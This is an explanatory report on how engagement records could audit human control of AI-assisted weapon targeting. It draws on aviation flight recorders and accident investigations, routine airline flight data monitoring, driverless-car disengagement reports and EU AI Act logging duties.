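# Civilian Precedents for Recording and Auditing Human Oversight of Automation, and Their Use for Weapons

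## What a record of human control has to show

Human control over a weapon is a person's informed ability to decide on, supervise and stop its use of force. It has become a policy issue because software now does much of the work before an attack. The software searches sensor data for possible targets, ranks them and, in some systems, chooses when to fire. An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target, from selection to effect. How much of it is left to a person varies between systems and sometimes between uses of the same system.

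In an audit of human control, someone other than the operator checks whether the operator met a required standard. The auditor needs an engagement record, which stores what the system sensed and proposed, what the operator saw and did, and when. Airlines, road regulators, financial markets and EU law on artificial intelligence (AI) already use or require records of people supervising machines, and these precedents can help show what such records can establish.

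### Why anyone would check

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and technology that relevant personnel can audit. The appropriate level is not settled. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the setting. The White House has since ordered an update.

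Officials still speak of human control as a fact. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in 2026, as Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. That claim covers what people did in thousands of separate engagements, and nobody outside the chain of command can test it without records.

The pace of targeting makes the claim harder to take on trust. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that a targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" in the war with Iran. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) also credits them with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but gives no figure for the time a person spent on each target.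 US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that campaign, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). That is about one every 86 seconds. How much attention each target got depends on how many people shared the work, which the total does not show. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

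Inspecting the weapon also does not establish whether a person controlled a particular attack. Under the US definition, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, but its software may still find the targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize them and time the shot. The operator may do no more than give a single approval. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator must still decide whether to attack or abort. Design settings and operating procedure impose that requirement. If a unit changed them, the drone would look the same from outside, and only a record of the particular engagement could show the difference.

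### Action, opportunity and judgment

Auditors can use existing definitions of human control to decide what to look for. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, compares four of them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wants operators to make informed, conscious decisions, with enough information to be sure that the attack is lawful. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, adds "active cognitive participation" and enough time to deliberate. It also wants a quick way to call off the attack, as do the campaign group Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross in some form. Merely pressing a button would not satisfy any of the four definitions. Article 36 gives the example of an operator who presses "fire" every time a light comes on and knows nothing else.

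An engagement record might therefore show three separate things: that a person acted, that they had the information and time to judge, and that they did judge.

A person's action is the easy part to record. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for managing software agents, lists what the record of a human decision should contain: who approved, with what authority, what information the system presented, what the person decided, when, and with what changes. It also distinguishes a log, which is whatever the software writes out, from an audit record, which has rules on retention, access and integrity.

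A record must contain more to show that a human had the opportunity to intervene. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that an auditor could not establish this from a plain log that stores only each action, its time and whether the rules permitted it. Such a log does not record whether anyone had the authority to intervene or a usable window in which to do so, and making it tamper-proof would not add that information. Janssen relies on constructed cases, and a planned experiment with expert panels had produced no results when the report came out, but the reasoning on this one question holds without the experiment.

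Even a record with the right fields does not settle how much information and time are enough. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports by Human Rights Watch and the journalist Yuval Abraham of officers who approved an AI system's targets in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. The paper treats these officers as present but not in control. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm one attribute but far too short to ask why the software picked that individual, so a duration means little without knowing what the operator had to decide. Sometimes physics limits the time available. DiNapoli quotes a former operator of C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, who described the job as pressing a button to authorise the weapon, at the limit of human reaction time.

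No instrument records an operator's judgment. An operator who studies a target and agrees with the software presses the same button as one who agrees without looking. Asking operators afterwards also gives weak evidence, because someone affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, may sincerely believe that the decision was their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research from 1999 in which flight crews followed an automated recommendation they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also describes an experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's score decided no more accurately and anchored on the number.

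So an auditor has to infer judgment from behaviour, mostly over many engagements. To illustrate how many, suppose 5 of every 100 proposals are wrong, and a careful operator catches four of those five while approving everything else. That operator approves 96 per cent of proposals, while one who never looks approves all of them. Over 20 proposals, the careful operator still has a 44 per cent chance of approving every one (0.96 to the power of 20), so 20 straight approvals are weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Over 100 proposals, the chance falls below 2 per cent, and an unbroken run of approvals starts to suggest rubber-stamping.

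The calculation is reliable only if the auditor knows how often the software is wrong, and that rate varies with conditions. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow, according to Just Security's article on the bills before Congress.

It helps a little if the record also shows that an operator asked for a second camera angle, corrected the coordinates or rejected a proposal. A bipartisan bill that Axios described in *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after enactment, and that check would leave its own timestamp. But people can carry out a second check without thinking, just as they can the first.

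One objection to focusing so closely on the operator comes from DiNapoli, who holds that people also exercise control when they design and test a system and when they oversee its general performance, and that less involvement at one stage calls for more at another. On this view, the ability to intervene in each attack is too narrow a test, and defensive systems already in service would fail it. The Red Cross doubts that control during development can make up for having little or no control at the moment of attack.

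An auditor doesn't have to settle that dispute, but does need a record that covers more than the operator's actions. When the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. A record of only the crew's actions would have supported the Navy's initial conclusion.

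### An invented engagement

The following engagement and its timings are invented. A system proposes a target at 0 seconds. The operator opens the sensor feed at 3 seconds and approves at 7. The weapon is released at 9 seconds and strikes at 40.

| Time | Step | What the equipment could log | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The system proposes a target | Sensor images, software version, type of target, confidence score, the exact screen on display | What lay outside the sensor's view; whether the operator was looking |
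| 3 s | The operator opens the sensor feed | Operator's identity, which feed, zoom level, other proposals waiting | Where the operator looked and what they noticed |
| 7 s | The operator approves | The approval, the operator's authority, warnings on screen, any change to the proposal | Whether the operator formed a view of the target or accepted the system's |
| 9 s | The weapon leaves | Release command, weapon status, whether a cancel control was live | Whether the operator knew that cancelling was possible |
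| 40 s | The weapon strikes | Time and place of impact, last images, any abort command | Who was there, unless someone finds out; whether silence since release meant continued assent |

The log would prove that a person acted. Its one firm number on opportunity would be the four seconds that the feed was open before the approval. Four seconds is more likely to be enough for a lone missile launcher in a desert that the operator had watched all morning than for a van in a town. A log that starts at 0 seconds would omit the morning of watching and make a well-informed operator look hasty.

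The 31 seconds of flight also matter. If the weapon would have obeyed an abort command until, say, the 35th second, the operator had far longer to stop the attack than to approve it. If the link was lost at release, the operator had two seconds to stop it. The auditor can tell which happened only if the record includes the last moment at which an abort would have worked, which is a concrete version of Janssen's usable window.

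The log supports almost no conclusion about the operator's judgment. An operator who had the feed open for four seconds may have checked the vehicle's shape and surroundings, or may have opened the feed only because the software would not accept an approval without it.

### The five parts of an audit

A good log is only the start of an audit. Every audit has five parts, and each comes with a question:

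- Capture: what did the equipment store about the system and the operator?
- Custody: who can hold, copy, alter or delete the record?
- Analysis: who compares the record with the standard, and how?
- Disclosure: who outside the unit learns the result?
- Consequence: what changes afterwards for the operator, the unit or the software?

A failure in any one of them can make the rest useless. The invented engagement could produce a perfect record, but that wouldn't help if the unit that fired kept the only copy and wiped the drive after a week. An analyst could find a pattern of four-second approvals, but that wouldn't help if classification kept the finding from anyone with the power to slow the work down. Consequence also affects capture. If commanders punish approvals that come within five seconds of opening the feed, operators will learn to wait for six, and the records will improve without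 any increase in scrutiny.

Lawmakers have so far focused more on keeping records than on what those records should contain. Just Security found that several US Senate bills from 2026 call for audit logs or the retention of targeting records but give little guidance on what information is needed to reconstruct an AI-assisted decision.

### The civilian precedents

Aviation has the most to offer because it has had to solve several of these problems separately. Flight recorders, the crash-protected devices that store flight data or cockpit sound, are the precedent for capture. They let investigators reconstruct the last minutes of a flight when the crew cannot speak. But they are used after accidents, and rubber-stamping will mostly happen in engagements that end without one. Flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of ordinary airline flights, is the precedent for finding dangerous habits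 before they cause deaths. Air forces use it too, so military organisations already have some experience with it. Aviation also has long experience deciding who may use a safety record to punish the person in it, which strongly affects whether people are willing to be recorded or to speak frankly afterwards.

Road transport offers two precedents of a different kind. California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, the moments when control passed from the automation to a human driver because the technology failed or safety required it. These reports give the public a count of human interventions and also show the problems with comparing such counts. The second precedent is driver monitoring, which uses steering wheel contact or a camera to sense whether the person supervising the automation is paying attention. It comes closer than any of the other precedents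 to providing evidence of judgment, although a driver can watch the road while thinking about something else.

Algorithmic trading is the precedent for overseeing automation that acts at high speed. Trading software places orders faster than anyone can review them one at a time, so people have to supervise it through limits they set beforehand and the power to stop it. A weapons operator facing a queue of targets is in a position more like that of a trading supervisor than that of a pilot.

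The EU AI Act is the precedent for a general legal duty. It requires both automatic logging and human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. Janssen argues that a log can technically meet the logging requirement and still be useless as evidence of human oversight.

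## Flight recorders and accident investigation

A large airliner carries two kinds of flight recorder. The flight data recorder stores measurements from the aircraft's systems, and the cockpit voice recorder stores what the crew said and heard. Some aircraft, including the Boeing 787, combine both functions in one unit and carry two of them, one towards the front and one in the tail.

### What the recorders store

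US rules list 88 parameters that the data recorder must store on airliners built since August 2002. Some describe the aircraft's motion, such as altitude, airspeed and acceleration. Others cover the pilots' inputs through the control column, pedals and thrust levers, and the resulting movement of the control surfaces. The list also includes whether the autopilot is on, and the modes of the autopilot and the autothrottle, which sets engine power. Because all of these are recorded on a common timeline, an investigator can separate what a pilot commanded from what the automation commanded and what the aircraft then did.

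The recorder samples each parameter at a fixed rate. Under the US rules, it stores vertical acceleration eight times a second, but airspeed and autopilot status only once a second. The rate limits how precisely an investigator can time events. If a recorder samples two switches once a second and their changes show up one second apart, the real gap could be from just over zero to just under two seconds.

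The data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours and writes over anything older. The voice recorder has four channels, one of them for a microphone that picks up sound from the whole cockpit, including alarms, engine noise and the click of switches. Both recorders store their memory in an armoured capsule, which must survive a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, and the water pressure at a depth of about 6,000 metres to pass certification. If the recorder is under water, a beacon sends out sound pulses for 90 days.

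Until recently, US rules required cockpit voice recorders to keep only two hours of sound. Congress ordered a change in 2024, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) implemented it in *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). The new minimum of 25 hours matches international and European standards, according to AVweb's *FAA Sets 25-hour Cockpit Voice Recorder Standard for New Aircraft*. It applies to airliners with 30 or more seats built on or after 16 May 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026). For certain other aircraft, an FAA notice applies it to those built from 2 February 2027. The rule does not cover existing aircraft, but the 2024 law requires airlines to refit many of them by 2030, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New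 Aircraft Production* (2026).

### From wreckage to report

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes runs the investigation and takes custody of the wreckage and the recorders. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based, each have the right to send a representative. The airline therefore does not investigate itself, and a national agency that wanted to protect its own airline or manufacturer would have to do so in front of foreign specialists.

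The investigating agency reads the recorders in its own laboratory or uses another country's laboratory or equipment. Specialists then match the flight data to the voice recording, the wreckage, radar tracks and interviews. Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days. The agency sends its draft final report to the other participating countries for comment, and should publish the final version within 12 months if possible. If it misses that date, it should issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

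Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Pilots and mechanics have more reason to speak openly to an investigator who isn't building a case against them. An investigator looking for someone to blame may also stop at the last person who touched the controls, as the US Navy at first did with the crew of the USS John S. McCain. Investigators have little power to impose consequences, because they make safety recommendations that regulators and companies can decline. Courts and prosecutors can hold separate proceedings, and this report later discusses how far they may use the safety record.

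Voice recordings get the strictest protection because they capture people at work who cannot opt out of being recorded. Under Annex 13, countries are not to release them for any purpose other than the investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations. National practice differs. US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from publishing the audio, but the agency routinely publishes a transcript of the relevant parts along with much of the flight data.

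### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) opened an investigation which, according to the Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025), follows Annex 13. Heat and impact had damaged the rear recorder too badly to read. The forward one yielded about 49 hours of flight data and two hours of audio, which investigators downloaded with equipment from the NTSB, as Aviation Today reported.

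The bureau's preliminary report, whose timeline Live From A Lounge reproduced, puts lift-off at 08:08:39 UTC. About three seconds later, the two engines' fuel control switches moved from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart, and both engines lost power. About ten seconds after the cutoff, the first switch returned to RUN, and the second followed four seconds later. The engines had begun to restart, but the aircraft was too low for them to recover in time. The recording stopped at 08:09:11, according to STAT Times' *AAIB report finds fuel supply cut off after Air India 787 liftoff*.

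Without the recorder, the wreckage would have misled the investigators about both the thrust and the fuel supply. They found both thrust levers near idle, which might suggest that the crew had reduced power, but the data showed the levers at takeoff thrust until impact, according to the report quoted in AeroInside's *India B788 at Ahmedabad on Jun 12th 2025*. They also found both fuel switches at RUN, so their positions did not show that the fuel had ever been off.

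Yet the same data do not identify who moved the switches, or establish that anyone did. A data recorder stores a switch's position as an electrical signal and has no sensor to detect a hand on the switch. The voice recording helps only a little. Citing the preliminary report, Fortune (2025) wrote that one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he hadn't. Matching each voice to a pilot would show who asked and who denied it, but not whether the denial was correct or whether anyone intended to cut off the fuel.

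Physical evidence can help show whether the switches slipped by accident. A pilot has to lift each switch over a stop before moving it, so a worn stop might have let a switch slip. *Air India Crash* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, says the government told Parliament in July 2026 that investigators had found no abnormality in this locking mechanism, and that an examination of the whole thrust control module was under way in Seattle. That makes an accidental slip less likely but leaves open both a deliberate movement and an electrical fault. The Federation of Indian Pilots favours a fault. Chitra, in *FPJ Exclusive*, reported that the federation's simulator tests suggested the switches had stayed at RUN in the first seconds of the flight. A simulator reproduces how a 787 is meant to behave, so the tests are weak evidence about the wiring of one particular aircraft. A fault would also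 have had to change two signals a second apart and then change both back. Still, the federation is right that a recorded switch position does not prove that a person moved the switch.

A cockpit camera would probably have settled the matter. The NTSB has recommended cockpit image recorders for more than twenty years, but the FAA has not required them, and pilots' unions have opposed them as an intrusion.

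The final report has taken longer than Annex 13 recommends, and seventeen months after the crash there was still no official explanation of how and why the switches moved. The bureau had told India's Supreme Court to expect a draft in October 2026. James's *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told* (2026) reported that on 18 November the government said it needed another two to three weeks. According to Prokerala's *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe nearing completion* (2026), the bureau had counted 49 of 66 investigative steps as complete in an earlier affidavit, and it still had to send its draft to the NTSB for comment.

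The bureau has not shared the recordings. In July it told the court that Indian rules impose an "absolute statutory prohibition" on giving cockpit recordings to the public or any outside committee, according to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026). It also argued that the law gives it sole authority to investigate and leaves no basis for a parallel inquiry, according to Yadav's *Air India crash report likely in Oct*. The captain's father is among those asking the court for an independent inquiry.

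Relatives of the dead object that the bureau has already disclosed the part of the recording that points towards the pilots. In The Pioneer's *AI-171 crash victims’ kin seek black box data* (2026), one of them, Romin Vahora, asks how anybody could check a summary without the underlying data. The objection is fair, because the preliminary report paraphrased a single exchange without the words around it or the names of the speakers, and readers have had to guess at the rest. Either full secrecy or a full transcript would have been easier to defend. The foreign representatives can check the bureau's reading of the data, but they are part of the same confidential process, so their agreement may not satisfy someone who distrusts that process.

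### Asiana 214

The recorders from the crash of Asiana flight 214 revealed a failure to supervise automation. On 6 July 2013 the Boeing 777 hit the sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco, killing three of the 307 people on board. The pilot flying was still training on the 777, supervised by an instructor in the other seat.

The NTSB reconstructed the approach from the recorders and from interviews with the crew. The aircraft was too high, and at about 1,600 feet the pilot selected an autopilot mode that flies to whatever altitude the crew has set. The crew had set 3,000 feet in case they needed to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, pulling the levers back put the autothrottle into "hold", where it leaves the levers in place and stops controlling speed.

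The crew's target landing speed was 137 knots. The aircraft was flying at 134 knots at 500 feet and 118 knots at 200 feet. The levers did not start to move forward until about eight seconds before impact, and three seconds before impact the speed had fallen to 103 knots. According to the NTSB, none of the three pilots in the cockpit had noticed the change to "hold", although the display showed it.

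The pilot's inputs and the automation modes together show that the pilot's own action had switched off the speed control, and that nobody made up for it for more than a minute. Without the mode data, investigators would have seen only that the pilot chose idle power, as pilots often do when they are too high. They needed the lever data to see why the autothrottle had stopped controlling speed. They learned the reason for the pilot's inaction from the interview, in which the pilot described believing that the autothrottle would keep the speed up by itself. If the crew had died, investigators could still have shown that supervision failed, but they would have had to guess at that belief.

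The NTSB could also make its finding because everyone knew the standard in advance. The crew had a target speed, so each second they flew below it without correcting counted as evidence of poor monitoring. In explaining the causes, the board also criticised the complexity of the 777's automation and the way Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described it, and it recommended changes to the manuals and the training.

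### Lost recordings

Recorders can also fail to preserve evidence, sometimes for ordinary reasons. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737 MAX, shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely and everyone survived. Nobody pulled the voice recorder's circuit breaker in time, so it kept running on the ground and within two hours had recorded over the emergency. Investigators lost the audio of the alarms and the crew's conversation, even though the recorder was undamaged. A 25-hour recorder would have kept that audio for about a day, but someone would still have had to cut the power within that time.

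Both flight recorders on Jeju Air flight 2216 stopped about four minutes before the aircraft hit an embankment beyond the runway at Muan, South Korea, on 29 December 2024, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. The Boeing 737 had struck birds on its approach and landed without its wheels down. The recorders apparently stopped because the aircraft had lost electrical power, and they missed most of the crew's decisions in the emergency. US rules have required a ten-minute backup supply for the voice recorder on airliners built since April 2010, but the Jeju aircraft was built in 2009 and had none.

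### A recorder for the invented engagement

Suppose the operator in the invented engagement had worked at a station with both recorders, built to airline standards. The data recorder would store the operator's inputs and the software's mode, including whether the software was set to wait for approval. At one sample a second, a recorded gap of four seconds between opening the sensor feed and approving could have been anything between three and five seconds.

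This record would be most useful for the 31 seconds of flight. If the screen had shown a warning at 15 seconds, and the operator had a working cancel control and a rule that required its use, then failure to cancel before the strike would be evidence of failed supervision, much as the falling airspeed was on Asiana 214. The approval at 7 seconds is harder to judge, because there is no standard like Asiana's target speed of 137 knots for how closely someone should examine a van.

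The voice recorder would help only if somebody spoke. Airline pilots work in pairs and have to call out what they see and change, so even a missing callout can be informative. An operator who approves a target alone and in silence would leave an empty recording. If two people had discussed the van, the recording might reveal a doubt or a misunderstanding that a log of the button press would not show.

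Investigators would also need a reason to collect the recordings before the equipment overwrote them. An airliner crash is obvious, and Annex 13 procedures begin once the accident is known. But if a strike hit the wrong van and the first complaint arrived a week later, a recorder that keeps only the last 25 hours would have erased the engagement about six days earlier.

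## Routine flight data monitoring at airlines

Airlines use flight data monitoring to find risky habits that have not caused an accident. For example, a crew can land too fast many times and still stop before the end of the runway, so no one has a reason to open the crash recorder. US airlines call this monitoring Flight Operational Quality Assurance, or FOQA. The main US guidance is the FAA's *AC 120-82* (2004), an advisory circular that airlines can adapt but do not have to follow. According to the FAA, British Airways and Scandinavian Airlines already had more than twenty years' experience of monitoring by then.

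Recorded flight data can show that crews are skipping safety checks even when their flights end without incident. On 31 May 2014 a Gulfstream IV business jet ran off the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people on board. The crew had tried to take off without releasing the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked. The manufacturer required crews to move the controls through their full range before take-off, a check that would have revealed the problem. The NTSB found from recorded data that the same pilots had not done the complete check before 98 per cent of their previous 175 take-offs. The National Business Aviation Association then examined 143,756 business flights from 2013 to 2015 and found that crews had done only part of the check, or none of it, before about 18 per cent of them.

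### From the aircraft to the trend report

Airlines usually collect the data with a quick-access recorder, a separate unit that makes flight data easy to retrieve. Some models store more than 2,000 parameters, while crash recorders are required to store 88. Maintenance staff remove the memory card or download the data every 3 to 20 days, and some aircraft transmit it wirelessly.

An analyst at the airline runs the data through software that detects events, which are recorded departures from preset limits. Each limit combines a measurement with conditions such as a height band or a minimum duration. The FAA's sample event for high approach speed occurs when an aircraft below 1,000 feet exceeds its reference landing speed by a number of knots that the airline chooses. The FAA suggests separate limits for 500 to 1,000 feet, 50 to 500 feet, and below 50 feet, because the same excess speed matters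 more near the ground.

Airlines also grade events by severity. In the FAA's example, the software counts every bank steeper than 45 degrees, but a bank of 60 degrees or more may lead to a closer look or a call to the crew.

The analyst then has to remove false events. A faulty sensor can make the data show a descent that never happened. Accurate data can also be misleading, as in the FAA's example of an aircraft that appears to stray far from its approach path because the crew are switching to a parallel runway.

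The software hides the crew's identity from the start. Only a gatekeeper, normally a pilot from the union, can link the data to a flight or a person. Under the FAA's sample plan, the airline has seven business days after receiving the data to check whether they are valid. It then permanently removes the identifying details, and after that nobody can contact the crew.

A monitoring team of airline staff and pilot representatives reviews the results, once a month in the sample plan. If the team wants to ask the crew why something happened, the gatekeeper must agree and is normally the one who calls them. The crew might explain that air traffic control kept them high until late in the approach, which the aircraft's data would not show. The team can then recommend changes to training or procedures, and it keeps a log of each problem, the action taken and the outcome.

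The FAA found combined data more useful than the details of a single flight for tracing the causes of systemic problems. For example, high descent rates across every aircraft type at one airport suggest a problem with the arrival procedure, while high rates in only one type suggest a problem with that aircraft or its pilots' training. Airlines also take routine measurements from every flight, whether or not it triggered an event, to learn what normal flying looks like.

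### How the limit shapes the result

In a hypothetical example, an airline analyses 10,000 flights and calls an approach unstable if, at 500 feet above the runway, the aircraft is more than 15 knots above its target speed or descending faster than 1,000 feet per minute. Speeds at that height follow a bell curve, with an average of 3 knots above target and a standard deviation of 6 knots. The 15-knot limit is two standard deviations above the average, so about 2.3 per cent of flights exceed it. Sixty-two flights descend too fast, and 20 of these also exceed the speed limit.

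| Speed limit | Too fast | Descending too fast | Both | Unstable approaches | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 knots above target | 1,217 | 62 | 40 | 1,239 | 12.4% |
| 15 knots above target | 228 | 62 | 20 | 270 | 2.7% |
| 20 knots above target | 23 | 62 | 5 | 80 | 0.8% |

All three rows describe the same 10,000 flights. An airline that raised its limit from 15 knots to 20 could report a 70 per cent fall in unstable approaches without any pilot flying differently. Moving the measuring point from 500 feet to 1,000 would probably raise the count, because more crews would still be slowing down. The FAA therefore tells airlines to document every change to an event definition, and warns that mixing old and new definitions can distort a trend.

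Small samples also make changes in event rates hard to interpret. If an airline recorded 270 unstable approaches in 10,000 flights and 200 in the next 10,000, using the same limits, the fall would be too large to attribute to chance. But at an airport with only 100 of those flights, the airline should expect about three unstable approaches, and it could easily see none or five without anything having changed.

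### Pilots' objections and the US rules

US pilots had good reason to worry about having every flight monitored. In the late 1990s, AVweb's *FOQA* described their fears: the FAA might use the data to punish them, the press might obtain it under freedom of information law once the FAA held a copy, and lawyers might demand it in lawsuits. The article added that employers might use the data to discipline pilots, especially at airlines without a union. It also noted that removing names would protect pilots but not the airline, which could still face a penalty.

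These questions took about ten years of discussion and rulemaking to settle, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. The FAA's first proposal, in 2000, would have barred the agency from using the data to punish but allowed their use in "remedial" enforcement. Most commenters, including airline and pilot groups, objected strongly. The FAA dropped the distinction in its final rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001).

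That rule, 14 CFR 13.401, bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must follow an approved plan, act on the hazards it finds, tell the FAA what it is doing about them, and supply aggregate data. The protection covers only the data, so the FAA can still act on a violation that one of its inspectors observes independently. It can also withdraw its approval if an airline does not correct a continuing pattern of violations.

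The FAA's order *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Information* (2003) protects FOQA information from public disclosure once the agency receives it. Airlines addressed fears of discipline through agreements with the unions, and the FAA's sample plan includes a company policy that no pilot will ever face disciplinary action because of FOQA data. Protection remains weakest in lawsuits, because neither the enforcement rule nor the disclosure order stops a court from ordering an airline to hand over its own records.

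The bargain has held well enough for the programme to grow. Twelve US operators had programmes in 2001. By 2026, 57 did, and four more were awaiting approval, according to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*. The largest US pilots' union told the agency that it supported FOQA.

### Where monitoring is compulsory

No US airline has to run a FOQA programme. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, has called for flight data monitoring on aeroplanes above 27,000 kilograms since 2005. The EU legally requires it for commercial aeroplanes above the same weight. This threshold covers most airliners but excludes 70-seat turboprops such as the ATR 72.

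The UK's version of the rule, the CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring-aeroplanes*, requires the programme to be non-punitive and to protect the source of the data. According to the CAA's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, the duty applies to every aeroplane above the weight limit, so an airline cannot choose which of them to include.

This system allows broader exceptions to confidentiality than the US sample plan. The CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* calls for a written procedure, signed by management and crew representatives, that sets out when the airline may lift confidentiality because of gross negligence or a significant continuing safety concern. Crews should also report serious incidents themselves. If monitoring reveals one they did not report, they should file a report afterwards, so the confidentiality of the data does not keep them anonymous.

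Legal requirements get the equipment installed but do not guarantee that airlines use the data well. The *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025), from the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, identified a lack of minimum performance targets for collecting, processing and analysing the data, and of a minimum set of risks to monitor. Under EASA's new guidance, airlines should process, within 22 days or before the aircraft has made ten more flights, at least 80 per cent of the flights for which they collect data. The guidance applies from 1 January 2028, under EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2025/020/R* (2025). Until then, an airline can meet its duty to have a programme and still learn about a hazard rather late.

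### Does monitoring make flying safer?

The skipped control checks show that monitoring finds problems other methods miss, but the evidence that it prevents accidents is much weaker. The FAA reports that airlines with such programmes agree that these have prevented serious incidents and accidents, but this is the opinion of the people who run them, and there is no comparison group. The FAA also concedes that it is almost impossible to put a value on the accidents prevented. Airline accidents are rare, and safety equipment and training improved over the same decades, so no one can tell from a falling accident rate how much monitoring contributed. EASA expects its new guidance to improve safety but plans no evaluation beyond its normal inspections and contact with the industry.

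The best experimental evidence comes from a study of fuel use. In 2014 the economists Greer Gosnell, John List and Robert Metcalfe worked with Virgin Atlantic on an eight-month experiment that randomly assigned 335 captains to groups. One group learned only that the airline was measuring how efficiently they flew. Others also received feedback, personal targets, or targets with a donation to charity for meeting them. Captains with targets flew more efficiently than those who only knew about the measurement.

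That is strong evidence that data combined with targets can change how experienced pilots work. The evidence that monitoring alone can do so is weaker. Captains who received no feedback also improved, but because every captain in the experiment knew about the measurement, the economists could only compare their flying before and after it began. Saving fuel also differs from avoiding hazards, and the airline's feedback gave captains their individual results, whereas FOQA removes names.

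Counting violations does not by itself make people follow a rule, as unstable approaches show. Most airlines require crews to abandon an unstable approach and try again. Flight Safety Foundation research published in 2017 found that crews did so in only about 3 per cent of cases, even though many airlines had been counting unstable approaches for years.

### How crews use and override automation

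None of the several dozen events in the FAA's sample list measures which autopilot or autothrottle mode the crew selected. On Asiana 214, these events could have flagged the low approach speed but not the autothrottle's change to "hold". An airline could write an event for these modes, because crash recorders already store them. It would first have to decide which mode changes are hazardous, since crews change modes many times on a normal flight.

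Published research on crews' use of automation has relied heavily on sources other than flight data monitoring. A working group of FAA and industry experts reported in 2013 that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. The group drew on accident and incident reports and on notes from observers who sat in the cockpit during normal flights. Observers can hear a crew discuss the automation, which flight data do not capture, but they see far fewer flights, and crews may behave better in front of them.

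Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described a study that used radar data from the Boston area to compare these instructions with what the aircraft did. Pilots responded as quickly and strongly as the system's designers had assumed in only 13 per cent of cases. In 63 per cent they moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and in 24 per cent they moved in the opposite direction.

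The last figure may be less alarming than it looks, because some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that they could safely carry on. The radar data could not show whether a pilot had good reason to override the machine or had made a dangerous mistake, but an airline's gatekeeper could at least ask the crew.

### An event limit for weapon approvals

An air force or army could use the same method to look for hasty approvals. In the invented engagement, the operator approved the target four seconds after opening the sensor feed. A five-second minimum would flag that approval, but a three-second minimum would not. The reported rate of hasty approvals would therefore depend heavily on the minimum chosen, just as the reported rate of unstable approaches depends on the limits an airline sets.

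Airlines have a firmer basis for setting limits than militaries would have for setting a limit on approval times. Engineers can calculate how much extra runway an aircraft needs if it lands 15 knots too fast, but no similar calculation exists for how much more likely an operator is to approve the wrong target after four seconds than after ten. To set a defensible limit, analysts would need the times of many approvals and an independent finding on whether each target was correct. Without those findings, they could identify unusually fast operators but could not tell whether those operators were careless.

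The limit would also have to vary with the type of target, how long the operator had already watched it, and how many other proposals were waiting, much as approach limits vary with height. Someone who understands the work would have to remove false events, just as an airline analyst removes those caused by a switch to a parallel runway.

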